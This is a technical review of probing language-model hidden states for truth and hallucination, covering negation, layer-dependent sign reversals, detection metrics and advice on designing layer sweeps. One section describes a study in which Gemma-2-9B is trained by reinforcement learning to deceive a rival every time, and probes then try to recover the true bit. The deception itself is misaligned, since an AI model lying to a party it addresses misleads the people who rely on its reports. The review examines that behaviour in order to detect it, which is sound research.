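Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports enough numbers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to test the formula. At layer 14, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Assuming equal, bell-shaped spreads, the formula uses the cosine and the affirmative AUROC to predict an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated facts. It correctly predicts a reversal but underestimates its strength, perhaps because true and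 false statements were further apart or less spread out when negated than when affirmative.

Vicidomini then mixed affirmative and negated pairs and, without using the polarity labels, looked for the direction along which the true-minus-false differences varied most. Under the formula, this direction should be P whenever q exceeds g. At layer 15, it had a cosine of 0.959 with P and only 0.157 with G. Layer 14 is also the layer Vicidomini chose using affirmative data alone, so picking a layer by its score on affirmative sentences did not avoid the reversal.

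### A two-dimensional subspace at one layer

The formula comes from Bürger and colleagues, who were looking for the directions needed to build a lie detector that also works on negated statements. They gave LLaMA3-8B true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, on six topics such as city locations and chemical element symbols. They then estimated G and P by least squares and tested them on topics left out of the fit. G classified both kinds of statement well. P classified affirmative statements well but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones.

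To count the dimensions, they averaged the hidden states of each class within each dataset and looked for the main directions of variation. Affirmative statements alone had one dominant direction, which accounted for about 60% of the variance. When they included negated statements, they found two dominant directions, which closely matched G and P (cosines of 0.87 and 0.93). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third. They found the same structure in LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B and concluded that the two-dimensional truth subspace is universal.

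These results all come from a single layer in each model, layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, 14 in LLaMA2-13B and 16 in Gemma-7B. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 study of truth directions, uses the same ratio to select its layer. For a dataset with a single polarity, the squared distance between the classes is proportional to g² + q². A high ratio therefore doesn't show whether G or P dominates the layer, and the ratio can easily peak where both are strong.

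Poulis and colleagues found equal shares for the two directions at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing, with mostly P before it and mostly G after it. The 2024 result still holds for the layers it describes, but its claim of universality needs qualifying because it covered models and types of statement but not depth.

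The best layers in another study fit this account. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy on new kinds of statements, including those with "and" and "or", peaked at layer 16, where G already has the larger share.

Bürger and colleagues had also noticed exceptions. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated along G but not along P. City statements stayed separable even after the researchers removed both directions, which suggests that some features track truth only within one topic. They tested few types of statement and left open whether the result extends to larger models.

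### How a model could apply the "not"

Since p multiplied by itself is always 1, truth equals t·p times p. A model that represents whether Paris and France belong together (t·p) and whether the sentence contains a "not" (p) can get the truth value by multiplying the two. No linear probe can do this from the two features separately. A positive weight on the match gives the right answer for affirmative statements and the wrong one for negated statements, and a weight on polarity only shifts all scores of the same polarity by the same amount. If a probe trained on both kinds of statement succeeds on both, the model has already combined the two features in some non-linear way.

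*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that might do this. Zhou and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention first moves the representation of "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation, something like "not amphibian", to the position where the model answers. The truth probe recovers at the same depth, although the study did not examine truth directions.

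They also found that Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, against 95.2% of the affirmative ones, because attention in later layers promoted words associated with the negated term. Blocking that attention raised the share for negated prompts to 67.8%. A model can process a negation in its middle layers and still answer as if it were absent.

Causal evidence for the multiplication itself comes from a related task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption and a claim, either of which could contain a "not", and asked whether the claim must be true. If both describe the same event, the answer depends on the product of their polarities. They located parts of the hidden state that carry the individual polarities and their relation, then swapped these parts between prompts. Swapping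 the part that carries the claim's polarity produced the predicted answer at least 88% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Phi-4 Mini, even on the hardest control. In this task the fact is in the prompt, whereas the city probes depend on facts the model has learned.

### Counting, arithmetic and a direct question

A usable truth direction appears several layers later for negated sentences, and later still for harder tasks. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes for counting over five or six cities improved at about the same late layers as probes for arithmetic. At layer 12, the probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of just 0.65.

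Counting over two cities was the exception, with probes becoming near-perfect at layers as early as for single facts. To check that exactly two of two cities are in France, a model only has to check both, as with two facts joined by "and". The difficulty seems to start when the model actually has to count. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and it fell very little further with four or five.

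Probes trained on easier tasks also transferred poorly to harder ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore read the information at that layer, but along a different direction. Probes trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

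The truth direction also depends on the prompt. In the experiments above, the prompt contains only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the city facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. Differently worded questions gave directions that closely resembled one another.

In control tests, replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Dropping "Answer" but keeping the question brought the directions close to the original ones again. A meaningless opening sentence, followed by the statement and "Answer:", also changed the directions, though less than a real question did. Much of the change may therefore come from reading a position where the model is about to respond.

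The question changed the probes' directions and also improved their transfer between tasks. On plain statements, probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to the three city-fact tasks. With a question in the prompt, their average AUROC on those tasks was 0.96. The meaningless sentence did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on city facts, so the pattern depends on the model family.

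Poulis and colleagues list several limitations. They read only the final token, and a model might represent truth non-linearly or spread it over several positions. Harder statements are also longer, so length could explain part of the effect of difficulty. The probes may have learned other features that correlate with the labels, as happened with negation. The experiments do not connect the truth directions to the models' answers, and they do not cover reasoning models.

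### When two labels always coincide

Negation is one case of a wider problem. A probe trained on affirmative statements could have learned either "this is true" or "these two belong together", because both give the same labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game around this ambiguity. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival.

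A probe trained only on ally trials is therefore both a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe. On rival trials, its AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

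The two probes point in nearly the same direction in early layers and diverge only in later ones. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the cosine between them was about 0.98 at layers 4 and 8, 0.95 at layer 16, 0.40 at layer 24 and 0.53 at the final layer. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models showed the same pattern, with final cosines between 0.56 and 0.59. The labels coincide on ally trials at every layer, so the change must come from the hidden states. A plausible reason is that early layers carry only the bit, while later ones also carry the answer the model is preparing.

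A later layer does not always give a better truth probe. With negation, the affirmative city probe first reads a match and reads truth only at later layers. In the game, the order is reversed. The ally-trained probe reads the true bit correctly on rival trials at earlier layers and inverts only at later ones. In one training run, its score on those trials fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

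The cosine between the two probes cannot be used to tell whether one of them will invert. If the mixed probe followed G exactly, the formula for negated sentences would predict an inversion whenever the cosine is below 0.71, as it is in all four models at the final layer. But in the Llama and Mistral models, the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The two-direction formula is too simple for those two models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit.

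In a second version of the game, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Depending on the prompt, the rule set the bit to 1 when the first quantity was larger or when it was smaller. A probe trained only on "larger" prompts was perfect at layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, but on "smaller" prompts it inverted completely at layers 16 and 20, then recovered to 0.939 at layer 28. Up to layer 24, the probe was evidently reading which quantity was larger. Training on both rules removed the misleading early success, and that probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24.

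Two probes with perfect scores on ally trials can disagree on rival trials. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and another under a reworded one. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials with the reworded instruction, but on the rival trials their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.986 and 0.080.

The game is a limited model of deception because its answers are single tokens. In the main version, the prompt also includes the bit, so a probe may be reading a copy of the input. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers.

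A high score at one layer therefore does not show which property the probe has read when several coincide. The near-perfect score at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B could reflect truth, a match between city and country, or how predictable the last word is. These three coincide in nearly all affirmative sentences, so adding more of those sentences would not distinguish them. Negated sentences separate truth from the other two, but the test has to be repeated at each layer because the property behind a steady score can change with depth.

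## Vector length and attention distance: fixed measures that change sign with the layer

A probe's reversal depends partly on the examples used to train it, but some measures need no training. A researcher can use the same formula at every layer to calculate the length of a vector or how tightly a model's attention focuses on a few words. If such a measure is higher for hallucinations at one layer and lower at another, retraining can't explain the change, though the formula may be measuring different things at the two layers.

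### Three proposed types of hallucination

In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) sorted the token embeddings of 11 older models, including BERT and GPT-2, into 40 clusters of related words. Korun proposes that hallucinations come in three types, which differ in where the generated tokens lie relative to these clusters.

| Type | Proposed failure | Predicted sign | Example prompt |
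|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Centre-drift | The context is too weak to suggest a topic, so the model drifts to common, generic words | Low similarity to clusters, short vectors | "It is" |
| 2. Wrong-well convergence | The model commits to a coherent topic that is wrong for the context | High similarity to clusters | "She picked up the bat and" |
| 3. Coverage gap | The prompt combines ideas absent from training, so no cluster fits | Low similarity to every cluster | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

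The paper examined only embeddings and no generated text. One of its findings matters here: in GPT-2, rarer words tend to have longer embeddings.

A second paper, Korun's *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), tested the types on GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and had the model continue each one for 60 tokens. Because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, Korun repeated each experiment 20 times with the same 45 prompts.

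The types describe the prompts. Korun acknowledges that no labels confirm that the continuations were hallucinations of the intended type. One sample continuation of "The bank announced record levels of" begins with "deposits", which is sensible. The results therefore show how GPT-2 responds to three kinds of prompt. Type 3 is the closest to the "unfamiliar entity" label.

### The length reversal

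For each generated token, Korun measured the length of its embedding and the length of the last-layer state from which the model generated the token.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Position of type 3 | Median effect, type 3 against type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 3.112 | 3.112 | 3.223 | Longest in 20 of 20 runs | +0.61 |
| Last-layer state | 245.8 | 243.6 | 237.3 | Shortest in 19 of 20 runs | −0.28 |

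The effect size here is 2 × AUROC − 1, so the AUROC for telling type 3 from type 2 by length is about 0.80 for embeddings and 0.36 for last-layer states. A detector that flagged long vectors would work fairly well on embeddings but do worse than guessing on last-layer states.

According to Korun, type 3 prompts push the model towards rarer words, which have longer embeddings, and the shorter last-layer states reflect lower confidence. The taxonomy had predicted short vectors for type 1 rather than type 3, and differences in the hidden states but not in the embeddings. Types 1 and 2 were indistinguishable on both lengths.

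The explanation for embeddings is plausible, but it may have little to do with gaps in the model's knowledge. Type 3 prompts contain rare and even invented technical words, and a model that continues such text in the same style will use rare words more often. Korun lists this as a possible confound.

### What the two lengths measure

GPT-2 uses the last-layer state at one position to choose the next token, whose embedding enters the network at the following position. The two lengths therefore don't belong to the start and end of one token's path. The measured embedding also lacks the position information that GPT-2 adds before its first layer. Because the two experiments generated different text, the data can't show whether the tokens with long embeddings were chosen using short states.

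Calling the embedding length an input measure is also misleading, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's score is therefore the length of the last-layer state, times the length of that token's embedding, times the cosine between them. Multiplying the two average lengths gives about 765 for type 1, 758 for type 2 and 765 for type 3. The averages come from separate runs, but the two differences in length appear to nearly cancel in the chosen token's score.

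Another problem is that the reported last-layer lengths were almost certainly measured after normalisation. GPT-2 normalises its hidden state after the last layer, and Korun obtained the states through a standard option in the Hugging Face software library. For GPT-2, that option returns the last layer's output only in normalised form.

This step subtracts the average of the vector's 768 numbers from each number and divides the result by their standard deviation, which gives every vector the same length (√768, or about 27.7). It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. After that, vectors can differ in length only because the weights and constants vary across dimensions.

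This step can reverse which of two vectors is longer. Suppose a simplified version, without the subtraction or the constants, rescales each vector to length 1 and then multiplies its coordinates by the weights (3, 1). The vector (10, 0) becomes (1, 0) and then (3, 0). The vector (0, 100) becomes (0, 1), which the weights leave unchanged. The second vector was ten times as long as the first before the step and is a third as long after it.

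The length after normalisation thus depends on the state's direction beforehand, not on its length. For the last-layer states, the type 3 signal is more likely a difference in direction that the learned weights convert into a difference in length, although Korun describes it as "carried by magnitude rather than direction". The signal is not evidence that the residual stream itself was shorter.

The length after normalisation could still affect confidence, since it scales all the token scores, but the effect would be small. If the direction stayed the same, a state 3.5% shorter would shrink a gap of 5 between two tokens' scores to about 4.8, which changes the odds from 148 to 1 to about 125 to 1. Korun did not report the model's output probabilities, which would directly test whether length tracks confidence. The type 1 prompts are also evidence against such a link, because they have the longest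 last-layer states even though many words can follow "The" and the model should be unsure at least for the first few tokens.

The experiments also covered only the two ends of the network. In between, the order of the types could change gradually, at a single layer, or several times, or it could change only at the final normalisation. Korun's follow-up study again used only the last layer, and nobody appears to have swept the layers in between since. Such a sweep would need to follow the same tokens through the network and record the last layer's output before normalisation.

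### How strong the evidence is

Korun averaged each measure over a prompt's 60 tokens, then compared the 15 averages for one prompt type with the 15 for another. Type 3 embeddings were significantly longer than type 2 embeddings in 18 of 20 runs, and than type 1 embeddings in 13. For last-layer states, the corresponding differences were significant in only 3 and 4 runs, respectively. With 15 prompts per type, an effect has to reach about 0.43 to be significant, and a typical effect of 0.28 is well below that threshold.

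Korun estimates that 30 or more prompts per type would detect an effect of this size at least 80% of the time. A standard calculation gives a figure closer to 70 prompts per type.

Counting tokens instead of prompts would have made the results look much stronger. Tokens from the same continuation share a topic and a style, so 900 tokens from 15 prompts are not 900 independent observations. If any two tokens from one prompt have a correlation of 0.1 on some measure, then with 60 tokens per prompt, the variance of the average is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The 900 tokens would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

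Korun ran the tests counting tokens and again counting prompts, and the token-level tests found significant differences 4 to 16 times as often. In the most extreme case, similarity to the nearest cluster appeared to separate types 2 and 3 in 80% of runs when the test counted tokens, and in 5% when it counted prompts. The ratio describes how often a test finds a difference, not how large the difference is. It would also change with the number of tokens per prompt, and its top value comes from a single significant prompt-level run out of 20. The ratio is a good warning about token-level tests, but other studies can't use it as a correction factor.

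### Whitening, and a result that disappeared

GPT-2's last-layer states all point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine with the nearest cluster centre was 0.9936 for type 1, 0.9933 for type 2 and 0.9930 for type 3. In a follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) tried to make such small differences easier to measure.

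Whitening subtracts the average state and then rescales the result so that states vary equally in every direction. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. Korun estimated the average and the scaling from 40 separate prompts and kept the 256 directions with the most variance. The follow-up also doubled the test set to 30 prompts per type.

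Whitening helped separate the types, but only modestly. After whitening, average similarity to the nearest cluster was 0.180 for type 2, 0.172 for type 1 and 0.168 for type 3, the order the taxonomy predicts. Types 2 and 3 differed in the same direction in all 20 runs, and the difference was significant in 12, or 8 after correction for multiple comparisons. Types 1 and 2 differed significantly in only 3 runs after correction.

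A second whitened measure looked much better until the number of prompts per type was doubled. This measure is an entropy, which is high when a state is about equally similar to many clusters and low when it is close to only a few. (The earlier paper used the same symbol, H(v), for the average similarity to the five nearest clusters, so the H(v) results are not comparable.) With the original 15 prompts per type, types 1 and 3 differed in the same direction in all 20 runs, and the difference remained significant after correction in 13. With 30 prompts per type, it remained significant in 1.

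Repeating an experiment 20 times with the same prompts shows that a result doesn't depend on which tokens the model sampled, but not that it would hold for other prompts. When Korun split the hidden states into bands, the entropy effect in the 16 directions with the most variance reached 0.75 between types 2 and 3 and remained significant after correction in every run. Korun nevertheless treats it as an artefact of the 15 prompts. Korun accepts a similar result in the directions with the least variance as genuine, although it comes from the same 15 prompts and has not been put through the same test.

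The length reversal needs the same caution. With 30 prompts per type, the last-layer states for type 3 were still the shortest, at 238.0 against 244.7 and 243.2. The direction held in at least 19 of 20 runs, but the median effects shrank to −0.21 against type 1 and −0.16 against type 2. Some of the new type 3 prompts make false claims in ordinary words, such as one about a "proof that pi is rational". If rare words had caused the effect, it would be expected to weaken with these prompts, but the averages moved too little to settle whether they did. The follow-up did not measure the embeddings again.

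### Attention distance in a translation model

A study of machine translation gives a better test of a fixed measure, because it applies one formula to the same translations at every decoder layer. The data come from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They selected 3,415 German-to-English translations that were likely to contain hallucinations and had professional translators label them. The translators found 294 hallucinations of three kinds:

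- **Fully detached** translations have nothing to do with the source. A sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- **Strongly detached** translations keep a fragment of it. A complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there.
- **Oscillatory** translations repeat themselves, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

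The model has an encoder that reads the German sentence and a six-layer decoder that writes the English one. At every step, each decoder layer distributes a total attention weight of 1 over the German tokens. The detector uses optimal transport to measure the distance between this distribution and an even spread, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. A large distance means the attention is concentrated on a few tokens. When a translation is detached from its source, attention is often concentrated on irrelevant tokens such as the final punctuation.

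*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the detector and applied it only to the last layer. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended it to all six layers, numbered 0 to 5. The table gives the AUROCs.

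| Type | Layers 0 to 4 | Layer 5 (last) | Last layer, Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.584 at layer 0, above 0.93 at layers 1 to 4 | 0.750 | 0.964 |
| Strongly detached | 0.60 to 0.67 | 0.461 | 0.722 |
| Oscillatory | 0.667 at best | 0.374 | 0.698 |

In Onyshchuk and colleagues' results, hallucinated translations have the higher average distance (0.296 against 0.249), although the methods section says that a low distance signals hallucination. The AUROCs also make sense only if a high distance signals hallucination. Oscillatory translations therefore have less concentrated attention than correct ones at layer 5.

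The reversal for oscillatory translations is better supported than the one for strongly detached translations. Onyshchuk and colleagues count 164 strongly detached translations and 87 with repetitions, which gives a rough 95% range around chance of 0.45 to 0.55 for the first group and 0.44 to 0.56 for the second. The 0.461 for strongly detached translations is compatible with guessing, while the 0.374 for oscillatory ones is clearly below chance. The "confirmed-correct" comparison group also contains errors. It has 2,882 translations, but the original annotators judged only 2,048 to be correct, so at least 834 must contain some error.

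Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute the reversal to the last layer's role in selecting particular source words just before the model writes, which makes its attention highly concentrated whether the translation is good or bad. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5 but not one well below it, and it doesn't explain why the original detector worked on all three types at the same layer.

The two versions of the detector differ in when they average. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the attention over the whole translation and then measured its distance from an even spread. Onyshchuk and colleagues measured the distance at each step and then averaged the distances. For example, a four-word source might be translated in four steps. In a good translation, all the attention might fall on a different word at each step, while in a bad one it stays on the first word. If distance is the share of attention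 that would have to move to make the spread even, every step scores 0.75 in both translations, so the average distance can't distinguish them. Averaging the attention first gives the good translation an even spread, with a distance of 0, while the bad one still scores 0.75.

In a layer where attention is always sharp, the step-by-step version can therefore miss whether attention is moving across the source or stuck in one place. If correct translations have slightly sharper attention at each step, it will rate them as more suspect than the stuck ones. A second detector in the same study supports this explanation. It averages attention over the steps before comparing it with that of typical correct translations, and its AUROC for oscillatory translations stays between 0.79 and 0.81 at all six layers.

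The explanation is still incomplete, because the two studies also define the work of moving attention differently. Onyshchuk and colleagues count how far the weight has to travel along the sentence, and Guerreiro and colleagues do not. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time. A third detector, which checks whether attention keeps returning to the same source word, also fell below chance for oscillatory translations at layer 5 (0.414), so attention in these translations is not simply stuck on one word. The comparison does show that the sign depends jointly on the layer and the order of averaging, so layer 5 is not misleading in itself.

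The detector also has a limit that no choice of layer removes, because a model can attend to the right sentence and still misstate its content. When Onyshchuk and colleagues applied the detector to summaries, using the model T5-base, it classified about 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they chose the threshold on the test data.

### Reversals that depend on the kind of error

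Some fixed measures reverse with the type of error rather than with the layer. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) fed supplied answers to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and calculated three such measures at every layer. Two of these are the hidden score, based on the volume that a text's hidden states span, and the attention score, based on how much each token attends to itself. Earlier work had associated high values of both with hallucination.

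For incoherent answers, which repeated the same sentence with different numbers, the highest AUROC at any layer was 0.03 for the hidden score and 0.08 for the attention score, so both measures ranked answers in the wrong direction throughout the network. The repetition is probably the reason, because near-identical sentences produce similar hidden states, which span little volume, and in a longer text each token spreads its attention over more earlier tokens.

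The layer where a measure worked best also changed with the subject. The attention score detected wrong multiplication results best at layer 31, with an AUROC of 0.86, but wrong dates and wrong word counts at layer 16, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65. When Yeats and colleagues pooled the three subjects, the score's best AUROC fell to 0.60, because typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

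They largely removed this problem by comparing each answer with copies in which the number was up to 5 higher or lower. For the smallest errors across all three subjects, the comparison raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 at layer 30. The correction requires knowing which tokens contain the answer, which is easy with the study's fixed sentences and harder in ordinary text.

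## How to design a sweep: what to record and how to compare layers

The two versions of the translation detector gave opposite signs for repetitive translations at the same layer, probably in part because they averaged in a different order. Other small choices in a sweep can matter as much. The six steps below cover these choices in the order a researcher has to make them.

### Step 1: Fix the reading point

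A layer has at least five vectors to measure at each token: the residual stream entering the layer, the attention output, the stream after attention adds that output, the MLP output, and the stream leaving the layer. After the last layer, a sweep can also measure the normalised vector that the unembedding multiplies.

Published detectors differ in which vector they use. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) notes that ITI reads the outputs of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), while SAPLMA and CCS read the output of a whole layer. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reads the stream after normalisation. So a peak at layer 14 with one of these methods is not directly comparable to a peak at layer 14 with another. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) read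 at the same point between layers throughout, so that a change of reading point can't be mistaken for a change with depth.

Layer numbers also need care because libraries count differently. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library returns one entry for the embeddings plus one for each layer, so a 32-layer model gives 33 entries. Entry 0 is the embedding and entry 12 is the output of the twelfth layer. TransformerLens numbers its layers, which it calls blocks, from 0, and its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives separate names to the stream entering and leaving each block. The stream leaving block 12 is therefore the output of the thirteenth layer. A researcher who finds a direction in entry 12 and then edits the output of block 12 is one layer too late. The TransformerLens developers warn in *ActivationCache.py* that keeping track of indexes and dimensions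 is the biggest source of bugs. One sentence in the paper is enough to prevent confusion. For example, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) defines 0 as the embedding and L as the final layer.

The last entry may already have gone through the final normalisation, as in Korun's GPT-2 experiments. This can cause a sudden change at the end of the curve. Recording the last layer's output directly avoids the problem.

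In a LessWrong forum post, Cappelli argued that researchers should probe the MLP output instead of the residual stream. The forum's automated moderation rejected the post as too reliant on AI-generated text. Cappelli measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were at layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini. The score was 0.392 for the MLP output and 0.063 for the stream leaving the layer. In the six models listed, the MLP output scored 2 to 6 times as high as the stream.

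The score is 1 minus the cosine between the two classes' average vectors, so anything the classes share moves it towards zero. Suppose the MLP adds (1, 1) on average for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. These vectors are perpendicular, so the score is 1. If the stream already contains (9, 0) for both classes, the sums are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so the score falls to 0.02. Yet the difference between the class means is (0, 2) in both the MLP output and the stream, and a probe on the second number separates the classes equally well in either. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), from the two sums would make them exact opposites.

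A real stream also varies from prompt to prompt. If some of this variation affects the second number, the classes become harder to separate there. A fitted probe can often correct for this, because the same variation may also appear in other dimensions, and the probe can subtract it. A linear probe can't remove variation that no other dimension reveals. The MLP computes its output from the stream, so it can make information about the prompt easier to read but can't add any.

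Cappelli's default test set has eight prompts per class. The published script reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the MLP figures. A fair test would be to train the same kind of probe at both points and compare the probes' AUROCs on new prompts.

A better reason to record MLP outputs is that they help show where the model adds a signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured how much each part of the model added along a direction that distinguishes real entities from invented ones. The MLPs added 42.3 to the gap between the two classes and attention added 7.5, with each of layers 18 to 25 adding roughly 5 to 7. The residual stream is a good place to detect the signal because it contains the sum of these contributions.

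### Step 2: Fix the token

Studies of generated answers mostly read the hidden state at one of five tokens.

| Token | What its hidden state can reflect | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question, and what the model is about to write | The same for every answer sampled from that prompt |
| First generated token | Also the first piece of the answer | That piece may be only "The" |
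| Exact answer token | The answer itself | Finding it requires a reference answer or a second model |
| End of first sentence | Usually a complete short answer | The answer may come later |
| Last generated token | Everything the model wrote | The model may have repeated itself or drifted off the subject |

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) uses the last prompt token because the model commits to a continuation there. But the hidden state at that token can't depend on an answer the model hasn't written yet. If a model answers the same question ten times and gets six right, a probe at the last prompt token gives all ten the same score. That score can estimate how likely the model is to answer the question wrong, but it can't identify which four answers are wrong.

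This state is easily confused with the one at the first generated token. The model uses this state to choose that token, and computes the other only after the token has entered the network. A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread about hidden states in seven open models reports a small check in Qwen2.5-0.5B that found only moderate cosine similarity between the state used to choose a token and that token's own final-layer state.

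Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, show that reading a signal at the last generated token can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". Reading the signal at the end of the first sentence instead improved detection on average for every method they tried. On trivia questions, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185. The improvement was smaller for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stops after one sentence. Reading at the end of the first sentence suits short answers, but a model that reasons before answering may not reach its answer by then.

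A probe can also average over several tokens, but the choice of weights matters. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that a probe that learns how much to weight each prompt token beat a linear probe by up to 23.1 AUROC points on a 100-point scale.

A layer curve applies only to the token position where it was measured, because attention moves information between positions at particular layers. A fact may be readable at a person's name by layer 10 but not at the last token until layer 18. Both curves would be correct, so there would be no single layer at which the fact becomes readable.

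Probes can also fail when a researcher moves them to another position. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer, trained probes on that word's hidden state and then applied them to the end of the answer. The probes still worked well above chance in Gemma-2-2b-it, but they were near chance in Llama-3.2-3B, and none gave a significant result in Qwen2.5-3B.

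The token position sometimes hardly matters. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Probes at two tokens near the end of the prompt gave nearly the same curve across layers, with peak correlations of 0.835 at layer 29 and 0.825 at layer 32. Researchers have to check this in each case before comparing curves from different tokens.

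### Step 3: Scale and centre at each layer

Some dimensions of a hidden state vary far more than others. This affects fitted probes because most of them use L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that limits overfitting. Suppose two dimensions are equally useful, but one has a standard deviation of 100 and the other of 1. To influence the score equally, they need weights of 0.01 and 1. The penalty on the second is then 10,000 times as large, so the probe will tend to give it too little weight. *Grounding Probes* (2026) therefore standardises each dimension, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

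The same problem arises between layers. If hidden states are four times as long at layer 30 as at layer 5, the probe at layer 30 needs weights only a quarter as large, and the same L2 setting penalises them a sixteenth as much. The curve may then change with depth partly because the penalty has weakened. Standardising the hidden states separately at each layer largely prevents this. The means and standard deviations should come only from the training examples, to keep test information out of the probe.

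Measures that need no training can also mislead without centring. Suppose a layer adds (10, 0) to every hidden state and a further (0, 1) only to those of false statements. The hidden states move by 10 for true statements and 10.05 for false ones. Subtracting the shared (10, 0) leaves movements of 0 for true statements and 1 for false ones. To centre their measurements, Jeong and colleagues subtract the constant that normalisation adds at each depth, and then the typical movement across tokens.

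Dividing each standardised weight by its dimension's standard deviation gives a direction in the residual stream. Comparisons between layers make sense only after this conversion. For example, if two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the standardised weights (1, 1) correspond to (0.1, 1) in the stream.

Repeating the sweep with every hidden state rescaled to the same length is also useful. If the signal disappears, it depended on the states' length rather than their direction.

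### Step 4: Refit the probe, carry it, or do both

Refitting a probe at each layer shows whether the label is linearly readable there. To check whether the same direction still works at other layers, apply a probe trained at one layer to the others without refitting it. A table with training layers as rows and test layers as columns shows both results. The AUROCs in this example table are invented.

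| Trained at | Tested at 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | **0.85** | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Layer 8 | 0.72 | **0.90** | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Layer 12 | 0.54 | 0.75 | **0.93** | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Layer 16 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.78 | **0.95** | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Layer 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.93 | **0.95** | 0.94 |
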